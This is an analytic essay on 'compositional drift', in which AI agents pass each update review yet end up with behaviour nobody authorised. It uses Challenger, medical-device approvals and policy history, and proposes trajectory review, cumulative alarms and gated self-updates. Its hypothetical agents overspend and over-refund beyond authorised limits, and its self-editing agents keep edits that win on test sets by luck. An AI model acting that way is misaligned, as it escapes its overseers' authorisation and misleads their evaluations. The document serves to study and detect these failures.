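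The evidence for Rasmussen's model is mostly a set of famous disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, in which he sees the same migration towards danger. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned his description into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. Because the simulation assumes the pressures he described, it shows that his account is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

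### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the process that led to the accident the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers met an unexpected problem, judged that the shuttle could tolerate it, and used that judgement as the starting point for the next one.

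The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

| Date | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | NASA engineers called for a redesign; Thiokol doubted that the problem was serious |
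| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Flights continued, and the damage did not come up at the top-level review for the next one |
| December 1982 | Managers accepted test results showing that the backup ring might not seal | NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded the main rings in two joints on one flight | Reviewers approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur |
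| January 1985 | After a cold launch, gas had passed a main ring and heat had affected the backup | Flights continued |

In 1984, reviewers relied on a calculation that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held its seal. The reviewers treated the difference of 0.005 inches as a safety margin, although the original design allowed no erosion.

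One precaution probably increased the damage to the booster joints. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joints, and in early 1984 NASA officially raised the pressure for this check to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty, and that the holes then directed jets of hot gas at the seals. The joints between booster segments were damaged on one of the first nine flights, and on more than half of the flights after the pressure went up. This was probably an interaction effect, in which a stricter test of the seals damaged the putty that protected them.

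The commission's list also shows that the damage did not simply grow from flight to flight, since the erosion in 1981 was the deepest that anyone ever found on a main ring in one of those joints. But the range of damage that reviewers had seen and accepted did grow. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares this record of past flights to an "elastic waistband", which stretched to hold each larger deviation. In the terms used for AI systems, the baseline moved each time someone approved a flight.

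Vaughan identifies two conditions that kept the process going. One was what she calls a culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money and needed to keep to its schedule, so it rarely stopped for a problem that seemed minor. The other was structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is. According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, and each flight had to pass four levels of review. But the higher levels depended on the project engineers for information, so they repeated the engineers' judgement instead of checking it.

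The feedback was misleading as well. A flight with a damaged ring was often followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. When damage became common, people took it to mean the joint was behaving as predicted. After the cold launch of January 1985, engineers thought such weather was unlikely to return, according to the Columbia board. *Challenger* launched a year later with its joints at 31°F, when the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F.

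Vaughan found that staff working on *Challenger* had followed every procedure, and that this convinced them they had done all they could to make the flight safe. Her finding is a useful warning for companies that point to a complete record of approvals.

The Challenger accident only partly fits the definition of compositional drift, which requires that a competent reviewer could have accepted each step. In January 1978, a NASA memo called proper sealing of the joint "mandatory" to prevent a catastrophic failure, and a second memo a year later described Thiokol's position on the design as "completely unacceptable". The commission blamed managers for minimising the problem, and some of their decisions look like ordinary mistakes.

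### Does drift appear only in hindsight?

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had been falling off for years, and the *Columbia* board found the same pattern of acceptance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, notes that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the 1986 commission is better independent evidence for her account. It described the growing tolerance for damage ten years before her book on *Challenger* came out.

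A more general objection is that every disaster looks like drift afterwards. Investigators know the outcome, so they pick out the decisions that led to it and pass over the rest. They also study organisations that had accidents. Suppose 90% of these tolerated earlier warning signs. If 90% of organisations without accidents tolerated similar signs, the finding doesn't help explain the accidents. The New Atlantis's *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?* makes this point about people who say they saw a disaster coming, since the public mostly hears from those whose predictions came true.

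*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) challenges the assumption that a technical failure always implies an error that someone could in principle have foreseen. It uses the case of an Aloha Airlines jet whose fuselage failed in flight in 1988. If Downer is right, investigators who look for a gradual decline may find one even where nobody could have known better.

NASA did stop flying shuttles, sometimes for months, when it found faults that clearly threatened them, such as cracks in a fuel duct. Histories of disaster rarely mention the problems it fixed, so they can make the agency seem more tolerant of faults than it was. The Columbia board also concedes that launching with known flaws resembled Russian roulette only in hindsight, since managers did not believe they were risking lives.

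The objection is strong against claims that an accident was bound to happen, or that drift causes most accidents. Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes "drift into failure" as a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace, but case studies of crashes cannot measure that share. The objection is weaker against the claim that NASA's standards shifted, because dated documents from before the accident show what reviewers accepted and when.

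This is a reason to record an AI system's baseline, and the rationale for each update, before a failure occurs. A company that reconstructs the history only afterwards will have the same difficulty as an accident investigator.

### When a system acquires a new purpose

Lawyers who study databases call a related problem function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Such a change looks like a little more of the same, but it alters the system's purpose and gives the people affected grounds to object.

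Suppose an office issues electronic badges to control who can open its doors. The fire officer asks for the door records to see who is in the building during an alarm. The facilities team then uses them to plan desk space. A year later, a manager who has to cut jobs asks for the same records to see which employees come in least often. This last use may need no new equipment, but a system for controlling doors has become a way of monitoring staff, and nobody asked the staff whether they accepted that.

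According to an essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, such cases should not be treated as exceptions, because algorithmic systems are built to take on new functions and repurposing is how they normally operate. That seems right about general-purpose agents, which companies buy partly because they can do tasks nobody listed in advance. A rule against all new uses would therefore be unworkable, so a company needs some way to decide which new uses require fresh approval.

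Function creep and compositional drift overlap but differ. A single decision to reuse a database can be enough for function creep, even if the software doesn't change, whereas compositional drift needs several lasting updates. The agent's official purpose can stay the same throughout those updates, as with the purchasing agent, which was still buying supplies in August.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

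Medical device law in the United States shows what can happen when a regulator mainly judges new products by comparing them with earlier ones. Under section 510(k) of the country's food and drug law, a company can often sell a new device without running a clinical trial, but it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

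The predicate may itself have reached the market this way, so the FDA can clear device D because it resembles C, which resembled B, which resembled A. Many of these chains go back to products sold before 1976, when Congress created the system and let most existing devices stay on the market.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain through 95 devices over more than five decades. The chain ended with DePuy's ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Its ancestors included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that had gone out of use because too many of them failed. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

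Companies could also cite more than one predicate. A new hip could resemble one earlier product in its cup and another in its ball, even though nobody had tested the two together in patients. The refund agent was able to pay out $400 because of the same gap, an untested combination of parts that each had a good track record.

The ASR XL's long ancestry shows that a product can have a complete chain of approvals without anyone having directly tested whether it is safe. It does not prove that the hips got slightly worse at each step, as in the "bio-creep" that medical statisticians describe. The ASR XL's own design may have caused most of its problems, in which case a clinical trial of that one device would have exposed them.

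The ASR XL case also shows a limit of trajectory review. If the FDA had compared the device directly with the oldest metal hips in its family, it might have passed, because some of those hips were poor. An AI company can avoid this problem by testing the first version of an agent against a standard of acceptable behaviour before using that version as the baseline for later ones. Regulators have since begun to write approval rules for AI systems that change after release, and some of these rules are meant to set such standards in advance.

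### Four ways that institutions change

Political scientists used to explain major institutional changes mainly by wars, revolutions and other crises. In the 2005 collection *Beyond Continuity*, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued that gradual change can transform an institution just as thoroughly. James Mahoney and Thelen developed the idea in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), which distinguishes four types of gradual change.

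| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | In 1993, New Zealanders voted to replace first-past-the-post elections with a proportional system |
| Layering | People add new rules beside or on top of the old ones | France added a broad income tax to a welfare system funded by contributions from wages |
| Conversion | The rules stay, but people use them for a new purpose | Germany passed a law on craft training in 1897 partly to weaken the labour movement; unions later helped to run the training system that grew from it |
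| Drift | The rules stay the same, but changing circumstances alter their effect | The US federal minimum wage stood at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while prices rose by about half |

The word "drift" is misleading here. Jacob Hacker, who developed the idea of policy drift in his work on American social programmes, used the term for rules that stay the same while the world changes around them. The minimum wage, for example, lost much of its value because Congress did not raise it. Policy drift is therefore closer to concept drift than to compositional drift, which comes from changes to the system itself.

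Layering is the closer match, as the French tax shows. The government introduced it in 1991 at 1.1%. By 1998 the rate was 7.5%, and the tax had replaced most of the health insurance contributions that employees paid from their wages. In his chapter of *Beyond Continuity*, Bruno Palier explains that different groups supported reforms like this one for different reasons, so they could agree on a measure without agreeing on where it would lead. Similarly, when several departments vote on an AI system's settings, each change can win a majority even though the combined result suits none of them.

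According to Mahoney and Thelen, layering tends to occur when defenders of the old rules can keep them but can't prevent additions, and when the rules leave little room for reinterpretation. The instruction files that Chakrabarti studied grew similarly, although no one was defending the old lines. Developers kept them because they had forgotten why the lines were there. In both cases adding something is easier than removing it, so the rules or instructions grow more complicated and their combined effect gets harder to predict.

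### Revisions to Anthropic's safety policy

AI companies also layer and replace their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept this structure but made it more flexible. Among other changes, Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. SaferAI, a non-profit that grades such policies, lowered the company's score because it had replaced some of the more precise thresholds with general descriptions. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released the first model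 that needed that standard.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety plans and report regularly on risk.

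Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that the tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. The AI policy publication Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics thought the company had given up its most important promise once it became hard to keep.

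The earlier revisions mostly adjusted the policy or added to it, which is closest to layering. Version 3.0 was displacement, at least for the pledge. Critics can fairly call the result a retreat, but the series is a poor example of compositional drift because Anthropic's leaders approved each complete version and published it with an explanation. Anyone could compare the 2023 and 2026 texts, which is the simplest kind of trajectory review, and see that the pledge had gone.

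But the new version may make future drift harder to notice. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time magazine that the change was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This is close to Rasmussen's point about visible edges, because people can see when they have crossed a fixed threshold, even if it may be in the wrong place.

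### When small steps are part of a plan

The comparison with politics fails in one important respect. People often take small steps on purpose, to reach a goal that they could not win openly. Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War, became known for "salami tactics", in which his party removed its opponents slice by slice. Mahoney and Thelen associate layering with people they call subversives, who follow an institution's rules while working to replace it. Policy drift can be deliberate too. A politician who wants a lower minimum wage does not have to propose one, and only needs to block increases while prices rise. (Gradual policy-making also has respectable defenders, who value small steps because they make mistakes easier to correct.)

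A planner makes a bad outcome much more likely than chance would. Planners can choose each step with the next one in mind, wait for a good moment and hide where the series is going. An observer who works out what a planner wants can predict the remaining steps, and removing the planner may stop the process. The purchasing example had no planner, only people with different complaints.

So the accident cases are the better guide to compositional drift, even though political scientists describe the steps more precisely. The accident cases also suggest that threats of punishment will do little good. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that penalties fail to deter people who have come to see a risky practice as normal, because such people don't think they are doing anything wrong.

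The two situations can be hard to tell apart from outside. An employee who wants an agent to spend money without supervision could request the same four updates, a month apart, and give the same reasons. A reviewer comparing the August agent with the January one would find the same change in either case. To find out whether anyone intended it, the reviewer would have to check who requested each update and what that person knew about the others.

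## Is this a distinct problem or a slippery-slope argument?

A sceptic could accept the findings on memory, prompts and training and still doubt that compositional drift is a useful idea. Warnings about where small steps might lead have a poor reputation, and many people think small steps are the safest way to change anything. A company could also use the word "drift" to excuse results it should answer for.

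### The slippery-slope objection

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer described the structure of slippery-slope arguments in a 1985 article. One person proposes something tolerable (the "instant case"), and another objects that it will lead to something intolerable (the "danger case"). The objector admits that the proposal is fine in itself, so the objection depends entirely on the prediction. Schauer notes that one can usually predict a slide in the other direction just as easily. For example, an edit that makes an agent ask fewer questions could be the first step towards recklessness, but one that makes it ask more could eventually lead to an agent too timid to be useful.

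Such predictions tend to persuade people more than they should. *Living on a Slippery Slope* observes that these arguments sound suggestive even when their details are vague or missing. The details matter because long chains of events often stop partway. If a disaster needs ten further steps, and each has a 90% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching it is only about 35%. The people in charge can also stop, and if they had the sense to approve only good changes so far, they would presumably reject a bad one.

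In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will take a decision B, which you oppose. He lists six ways that registering guns might lead to confiscating them and finds only two fairly plausible. Registration could make confiscation cheaper, because the government would know which houses to search, and it could give the government legal grounds to search them.

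Naming a mechanism gives people something to check, though it doesn't prove the prediction. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that one step only has to make the next more likely, not make the whole slide inevitable.

At least two of Volokh's mechanisms could affect how people review updates to an AI system. One works through attitudes. People tend to assume that the reasons for an existing rule are probably sound, and they then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Volokh adds in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of The Volokh Conspiracy's later serialisation of the article, that the effect depends on the reason people perceive. Suppose an insurer lets its agent settle claims of up to $200 because checking them costs more than they are worth. A year later, someone proposes a limit of $2,000. Colleagues who know only that the agent settles claims may infer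 that the company trusts its judgement and agree to the increase, even though trust was not the original reason.

This mechanism is a poor explanation when the earlier step produced real evidence. If staff have audited a thousand settlements and found them sound, raising the limit may be reasonable. The mechanism also requires a person whose attitude can change, so it does not apply to most of the records that an agent adds to its memory, because nobody considers them.

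Volokh's other mechanism is tolerance of small changes. People let a small change pass because they are busy, defer to whoever proposed it, or don't want to seem petty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* explains that legal rules are often vague at the margins, which lets precedents stretch beyond their original terms. An AI agent could stretch a vague instruction in the same way. Suppose an agent is allowed to book "modest" hotel upgrades without asking, and it books one for $40 and stores it as an example. A $55 upgrade looks similar to that example, and a $75 upgrade looks similar to the $55 one.

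But the agent will slide like this only if it judges each upgrade by the last. If it checks each upgrade against the original instruction, and that instruction sets a limit in dollars, there is no vague term to reinterpret. Tolerance of small changes also doesn't fully explain a sudden jump, as when two individually harmless edits let the refund agent pay out $400.

Compositional drift also differs from a slippery slope in how it ends. In a slippery slope, as Volokh defines it, somebody eventually decides on B, and opponents can still argue against it. In the purchasing example, no one proposed spending $8,000 a month with one supplier, so no one had a chance to argue against it.

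Agents that modify themselves add another difference. Volokh thinks slippery slopes would be unlikely among fully rational voters with unlimited time and a single favourite position on each issue, because a policy that was unpopular today would still be unpopular tomorrow. This assumes the voters stay the same, but when an agent updates its own memory, the update may change how it judges later updates.

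The slippery-slope objection works against anyone who claims that a particular edit will end in disaster, and it is a fair reason to doubt Tallam's claim that drift is the main failure to expect. It has little force against a finding that certain updates did combine, in a way that someone can trace. But even such a finding is no reason to reject the first update. Volokh warns that fear of a harmful later step can stop people from taking a first step that would have done good.

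### In defence of small steps

A company that became nervous about small edits might save them up for one big release, which would be harder to understand and undo. This is a serious objection because there are strong reasons to make changes in small steps.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic argument for small steps in 1959. He thought nobody knew enough about society to avoid repeated mistakes, so a sensible policy-maker should expect every policy to work only in part and to have some unwelcome effects. In a passage reprinted in Marketing Variety's *Succession of Comparisons (5b)* (2012), he gives four reasons why small steps help to avoid lasting mistakes. Similar past steps show roughly what to expect. No step has to solve the problem for good, so nobody needs to predict the distant future. Each step tests the predictions behind the previous one. Finally, policy-makers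 can often correct an error quickly.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a related argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he defended "piecemeal social engineering" against attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. A piecemeal engineer tackles one problem at a time and compares the results with what he expected. Popper also thought the engineer should avoid reforms so complicated that nobody could tell which cause had produced which effect.

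Lindblom's later paper *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) challenges trajectory review by arguing that people can't usefully survey everything that bears on a complex decision. The US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages at the time, with thousands more pages of committee hearings. Lindblom doubted that anyone could make all the comparisons a full overview would need, and thought that trying harder might even make the decisions worse. He observed that some policies, such as a budget deficit, are "simply upon us" without anyone having chosen them, and he didn't think this was necessarily a fault.

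His example also shows that the argument depends on people being able to see the combined result of their decisions. A deficit is a single number, and Lindblom notes that Congress usually knows when it has one, so members can respond even though they may never have voted for the total. There is no comparable figure for an agent's willingness to act without asking unless someone decides to measure it.

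The results of each step also have to arrive before the next one, or a series of small edits becomes the kind of reform Popper warned against. Suppose an edit causes a harmful mistake in one task out of 1,000, and the agent does 100 tasks a week. The first mistake will take ten weeks to appear on average. If the operator makes an edit every week, there is a 90% chance that the next edit will come before the first mistake, and by the time the mistake appears, there may be ten later edits that could have caused it.

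People can correct a problem quickly only if they can reverse the changes that caused it, and restoring an old prompt may leave behind memories that the agent stored under the new one. Someone also has to notice the problem. *Assessing incrementalism* reports Lindblom's view that every important value has a watchdog, so groups pressing their own concerns can protect a society's values better than any attempt at a complete overview. That may be true of a democracy with unions, newspapers and lobby groups. At the dental clinics, someone complained about every annoyance, but nobody was watching how much the agent could spend on its own.

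Trajectory review does not need the complete overview that Lindblom thought impossible. He advised administrators to study only the points on which the available policies differ. A reviewer does much the same by giving the January and August agents the same tasks and comparing the results, though the two versions are further apart.

Small steps are therefore still the better way to change an agent in most cases. But the argument for them depends on someone seeing the results of each step in time to reverse it. Where no one does, a small step is safe only if its effects are also small.

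### Who authorised it?

Somebody approved each update that led to compositional drift, and somebody chose to run an agent that could change. It seems too easy for them to say afterwards that no one authorised the resulting behaviour. If a restaurant owner lets the kitchen staff alter recipes as they like, and the food slowly gets saltier until customers fall ill, the owner is still to blame even though nobody decided to make the food that salty.

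In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, and whether they acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. He found it unsatisfactory to follow the common practice of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the result, or of blaming the whole organisation, which ignores large differences in what people did and knew.

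Under this standard, people at the clinics bear different amounts of responsibility. The member of staff who complained about long messages bears almost no responsibility for the glove orders. The operations team bears more, since it edited the prompt twice and could have asked what else had changed. If one person approves every update over a year, responsibility is no longer spread across many hands, and that person has much less of an excuse.

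But being responsible for a result is different from having authorised it. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described this gap as "the tyranny of small decisions". He started from the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Travellers used other transport when conditions were good and relied on the train when they weren't, so the railway could not cover its costs and ended the service. Every traveller chose freely, but none of them had chosen whether to have a railway. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn says that if 100 consumers choose an option, they wouldn't necessarily have voted for the larger outcome their choices produce. He describes such a consumer as "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

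Kahn contrasts these consumers with the business owner, whose larger decisions involve adding up in advance what many customers will do. An operator is better placed than a traveller in Ithaca because it can see all the updates to its agent and test their combined effect. "We only made small decisions" is therefore a weak defence for the operator, even when it is true.

Permitting a process is also different from permitting an outcome. A company that switches on an agent's memory permits it to learn, but whether the company has permitted a particular result depends on how much it specified. Tallam suggests that rules for persistent agents should state which kinds of internal change are allowed, how fast they may happen and who reviews them. If the clinics had said that the agent could learn which suppliers to use but could never spend more than $500 without confirmation, they would have authorised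 any choice of supplier within that limit, including suppliers they had never thought of. Buying a pallet without asking would then have been a clear violation.

Limits like this can make it easier to allow change. Volokh makes the same point about constitutional rights, which can make people more willing to accept a small restriction because they have less reason to fear a large one. The objection is right about responsibility, but people can be responsible for an outcome without having consented to it.

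### Learning or drift?

Operators give agents memory so that the agents will change. An agent that behaved in August exactly as it did in January would have learned nothing about its users, and the January version may not have been very good. Tallam accepts that "systems should adapt". If most departures from the baseline are improvements, a term that groups them with failures could do more harm than good.

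Unauthorised behaviour can be useful, so the definition does not require harm. But a reviewer still needs to tell welcome learning from drift that needs correcting, which is difficult when users' wishes change. Lindblom noticed that people in politics also revise what they want as they go along.

Suppose an assistant manages a lawyer's calendar. In March she keeps her mornings free for writing, and by October they are full of meetings. Two different histories could have produced the same October calendar. In one, she moved to a job with less writing and told the assistant to offer clients the mornings. In the other, the assistant offered a client one morning slot, she accepted it to be polite, and the assistant recorded her acceptance as a preference. It then offered more mornings, and she kept accepting them because she assumed the clients had insisted.

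We could tell the two versions apart by showing her the March and October calendars side by side, explaining how the assistant came to change, and asking whether she wants to keep the result. She would probably say yes in the first version, but might be surprised in the second. Distance from the baseline can't separate them because the behaviour changed by the same amount in both, and satisfaction doesn't work well because she accepted every meeting in both.

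This test has a weakness, because the assistant may have changed what she wants. After six months of busy mornings, she may have come to like them. A dated record would help show whether her wishes changed before or after the assistant's behaviour did, though a later preference isn't necessarily false. I doubt any test could settle such cases completely.

Her approval is also not enough if someone else bears the cost. Customers would approve of an agent that gives refunds too freely, so the shop has to approve it as well.

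Another possible standard is where the evidence for a change came from. Tallam distinguishes adaptation that the outside world constrains from adaptation in which an agent selects its own feedback. An agent that downgrades a supplier after three late deliveries is responding to outside events, whereas one that retrains on its own summaries could become more consistent with itself while losing contact with evidence that could correct it. Self-selected feedback is a useful warning sign, but outside evidence can mislead too. The five-star ratings that taught an agent to give refunds came from the customers it was serving. Feedback therefore has to come from outside and also measure what the operator cares about.

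The objection is correct that a departure from the baseline is not evidence of harm. An operator should treat the departure as a reason to investigate, and will often be right to accept the new behaviour and update the baseline.

### Does the term add anything?

Engineers already call it a regression when a new version does something worse than an old one, and they have tests for it. Researchers who study agents use the terms misevolution and goal drift. If compositional drift is just a regression that took several steps, existing methods should be able to handle it, and a new name will only add confusion.

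Goal drift and misevolution each cover a different range of cases. Regression is the most serious rival because it covers any loss between two versions, but the term doesn't specify which two versions to compare. The idea of compositional drift is distinctive because it predicts that the system will pass every review that compares one version with the next, but fail a review that compares versions across the whole trajectory.

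For a fair test, both reviews have to use the same tasks and tolerance. Otherwise the trajectory review might fail only because it was stricter. The test has four possible results.

| Step reviews | Trajectory review | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Passes | No drift that these tasks can reveal |
| At least one fails | Fails | An ordinary bad update, possibly with drift as well |
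| At least one fails | Passes | Later updates repaired or offset the damage |
| All pass | Fails | Compositional drift, if nobody authorised the result |

Direct tests of this prediction seem scarce. Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulation of medical software comes close, since it applied different approval rules to the same series of updates. But the researchers built a decline into the proposed versions, so the simulation cannot show how often real updates produce such a decline. Neither of Tallam's experiments compares step review with trajectory review.

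Whether a series of updates counts as drift can depend on how strictly each one is reviewed. Results from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado allow a rough check. When they trained Llama-3-8B on science, then code, then summaries, the success rate of attacks on the model rose by 4.6, 11.7 and 5.8 points. A reviewer who allowed rises of up to 12 points per update would have approved all three, and the final model would have been 22 points worse than the original. A reviewer who allowed only 5 points would have rejected the second update, and the case would have been an ordinary regression. In the four orders that began with code or summaries, even the 12-point limit would have stopped the first update. A fairly strict review of each update would therefore have been enough in this experiment.

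Zhang and colleagues' work on memory fits the prediction better. In their repeated experiment with 33 puzzles, accuracy fell by an average of about two points per pass over ten passes. One puzzle is worth three points, so the average drop per pass was smaller than a single puzzle. The researchers were measuring skill and did not apply an approval rule, but a reviewer using those puzzles to check each pass separately could easily have missed a loss that is clear over all ten.

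The prediction also applies better to small changes that accumulate than to updates that interact. A reviewer checking each step would have seen the refund agent's problem as soon as the second edit took effect, if they had tested the agent with a complaint about ten items.

A direct study would not be hard to design. Researchers could take the update history of a working agent, fix the tasks and tolerance in advance, and run both kinds of review on the saved versions, each with the memory it had at the time. They would also have to test the original version against itself several times to see how often a trajectory review fails by chance. If the outcome in the last row of the table were rare across many agents, companies could rely on ordinary regression tests and would have little need for a separate term.

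## What can detect or limit drift?

Suppose a company gives its agent a safety score out of 100, and every update lowers the score by 0.4 points. Step review rejects any update that lowers the score by more than 1 point. Trajectory review rejects any version that scores more than 2 points below the baseline.

| Update | Loss from this update | Step review | Total loss | Trajectory review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
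| 1st | 0.4 | Passes | 0.4 | Passes |
| 5th | 0.4 | Passes | 2.0 | Passes |
| 6th | 0.4 | Passes | 2.4 | Objects |
| 50th | 0.4 | Passes | 20.0 | Objects |

Step review never flags a problem, however many updates follow. Trajectory review flags one at the sixth update, even though it allows twice as large a loss. In practice scores are noisy, so a company also has to decide how much evidence of a decline it needs before it acts.

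### Cumulative alarms

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this in 1954, to help factories notice when the quality of their output was slipping. It keeps a running total of losses:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + loss − k)

Here S(t) is the total after update *t*, the loss is the measured drop in the score, and *k* is a small allowance subtracted at each update. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. If each loss is 0.4 and the allowance is 0.2, the total grows by 0.2 per update and passes a threshold of 1 at the sixth update.

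An update that improves the score lowers the total, but never below zero, so the cumulative alarm can also detect the loss of gains made since the original version. If the agent first improves by 5 points and then loses 0.4 with each update, the cumulative alarm goes off at the sixth loss. A comparison with the original version does not flag a problem until the 18th, when the agent is 7.2 points below its best.

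Random measurement errors partly cancel in the running total, while a steady loss keeps adding to it. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more drift. The table uses the same allowance of 0.2 and assumes that the random error in each measured loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Its figures are averages from a standard approximation.

| Threshold | Updates until a false alarm, if nothing is changing | Updates until an alarm, if each costs 0.4 points | Points lost by then |
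|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 180 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 940 | 15 | 6 |

A company that updates its agent weekly would get a false alarm about every 17 months with the lowest threshold, and every 18 years with the highest. But with the highest threshold, the agent would lose twice as much before anyone looked into it.

The allowance is usually half the smallest loss per update that the company wants to catch. Slower drift can go undetected for a long time. If the agent lost only 0.15 points per update, an alarm with a threshold of 3 would take about 88 updates to sound, and by then the agent would have lost 13 points. It therefore makes sense to combine the alarm with a fixed limit on the total loss.

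An error of 0.5 points is also optimistic. For a refusal rate near 90%, the company needs about 7,200 requests per version to measure the loss that precisely if it tests the old and new versions on separate random samples. Testing both versions on the same requests reduces the error, because neither version gets a harder sample.

### Tasks that nobody trains on

The reliability of a score-based alarm depends on the tasks used to compute the score. If developers, or the agent itself, also use those tasks to choose updates, the score can stay high while real performance doesn't improve.

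ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, tested how quickly this happens. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems, and another model proposed one edit to their prompt per round. An agent kept any edit that raised its score on a fixed set of 40 problems. Because the models' answers varied from run to run, an edit could win by luck. (An agent that typically solves half of 40 problems will beat its own previous score about 45% of the time.)

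The agents kept between 13 and 21 edits per run, each with a test result in its favour. ZayxShawn then checked each edit on 120 other problems, with the randomness in the answers switched off, and found that 72% to 100% of the edits brought no improvement. The smallest model ended up 4.9 percentage points worse than it started.

The remedy is to hold some tasks back from whoever proposes the updates. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that a task no longer counts as held back once its result influences an update. A company therefore has to track who sees the results as well as who sees the tasks.

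A fixed set of test tasks makes scores comparable over the years, but each use reveals a little more about the tasks. A company could keep one fixed set for occasional comparisons with the baseline and draw fresh tasks to decide on individual updates. If an agent has memory, the company should run the tests on a copy and then delete the copy, because the agent may otherwise remember the tasks.

### Removing one line at a time

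When a test reveals a problem, the obvious way to find its cause in a system prompt is to remove one line, repeat the test, put the line back and try the next. Anthropic found the harmful length instruction in Claude Code's prompt this way.

This method works well when a problem requires several updates together. The refund agent paid out $400 because of two instructions, and removing either would have stopped the payment. The method works badly when two instructions do the same job, like the two that kept email addresses out of the logs, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

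Testing pairs of lines would reveal the overlap, but a prompt with 39 instructions has 741 pairs. Even removing the lines one at a time will produce about two false positives if each of the 39 tests has a 5% false-positive rate. An engineer can run fewer tests by removing half of the lines at once, then repeatedly halving the group that matters, which takes about six rounds if one line is responsible.

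### Gates for self-updates

An agent that edits itself every hour can't wait for an engineer to test each edit. Ding and colleagues describe a "betting gate" that makes the decision automatically. It comes from ZayxShawn's paper and works as follows:

1. The gate gives the old and new versions the same tasks, and ignores any task that both solve or both fail.
2. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. When only the new version solves a task, the stake grows by half. When only the old version does, the stake halves.
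3. If the stake reaches 20, the agent keeps the update. If the tasks run out first, it discards the update.

Eight wins in a row are enough to bring the stake to 20, as are ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the gate checks the stake, so the gate can stop testing as soon as the stake reaches 20.

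ZayxShawn compared the gate with the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score. In some runs, the agent's prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement.

| Situation | Model size (billions of weights) | Edits kept by the usual rule | Of these, no real gain | Edits kept by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real improvement available | 1.5 | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
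| One real improvement available | 3 | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
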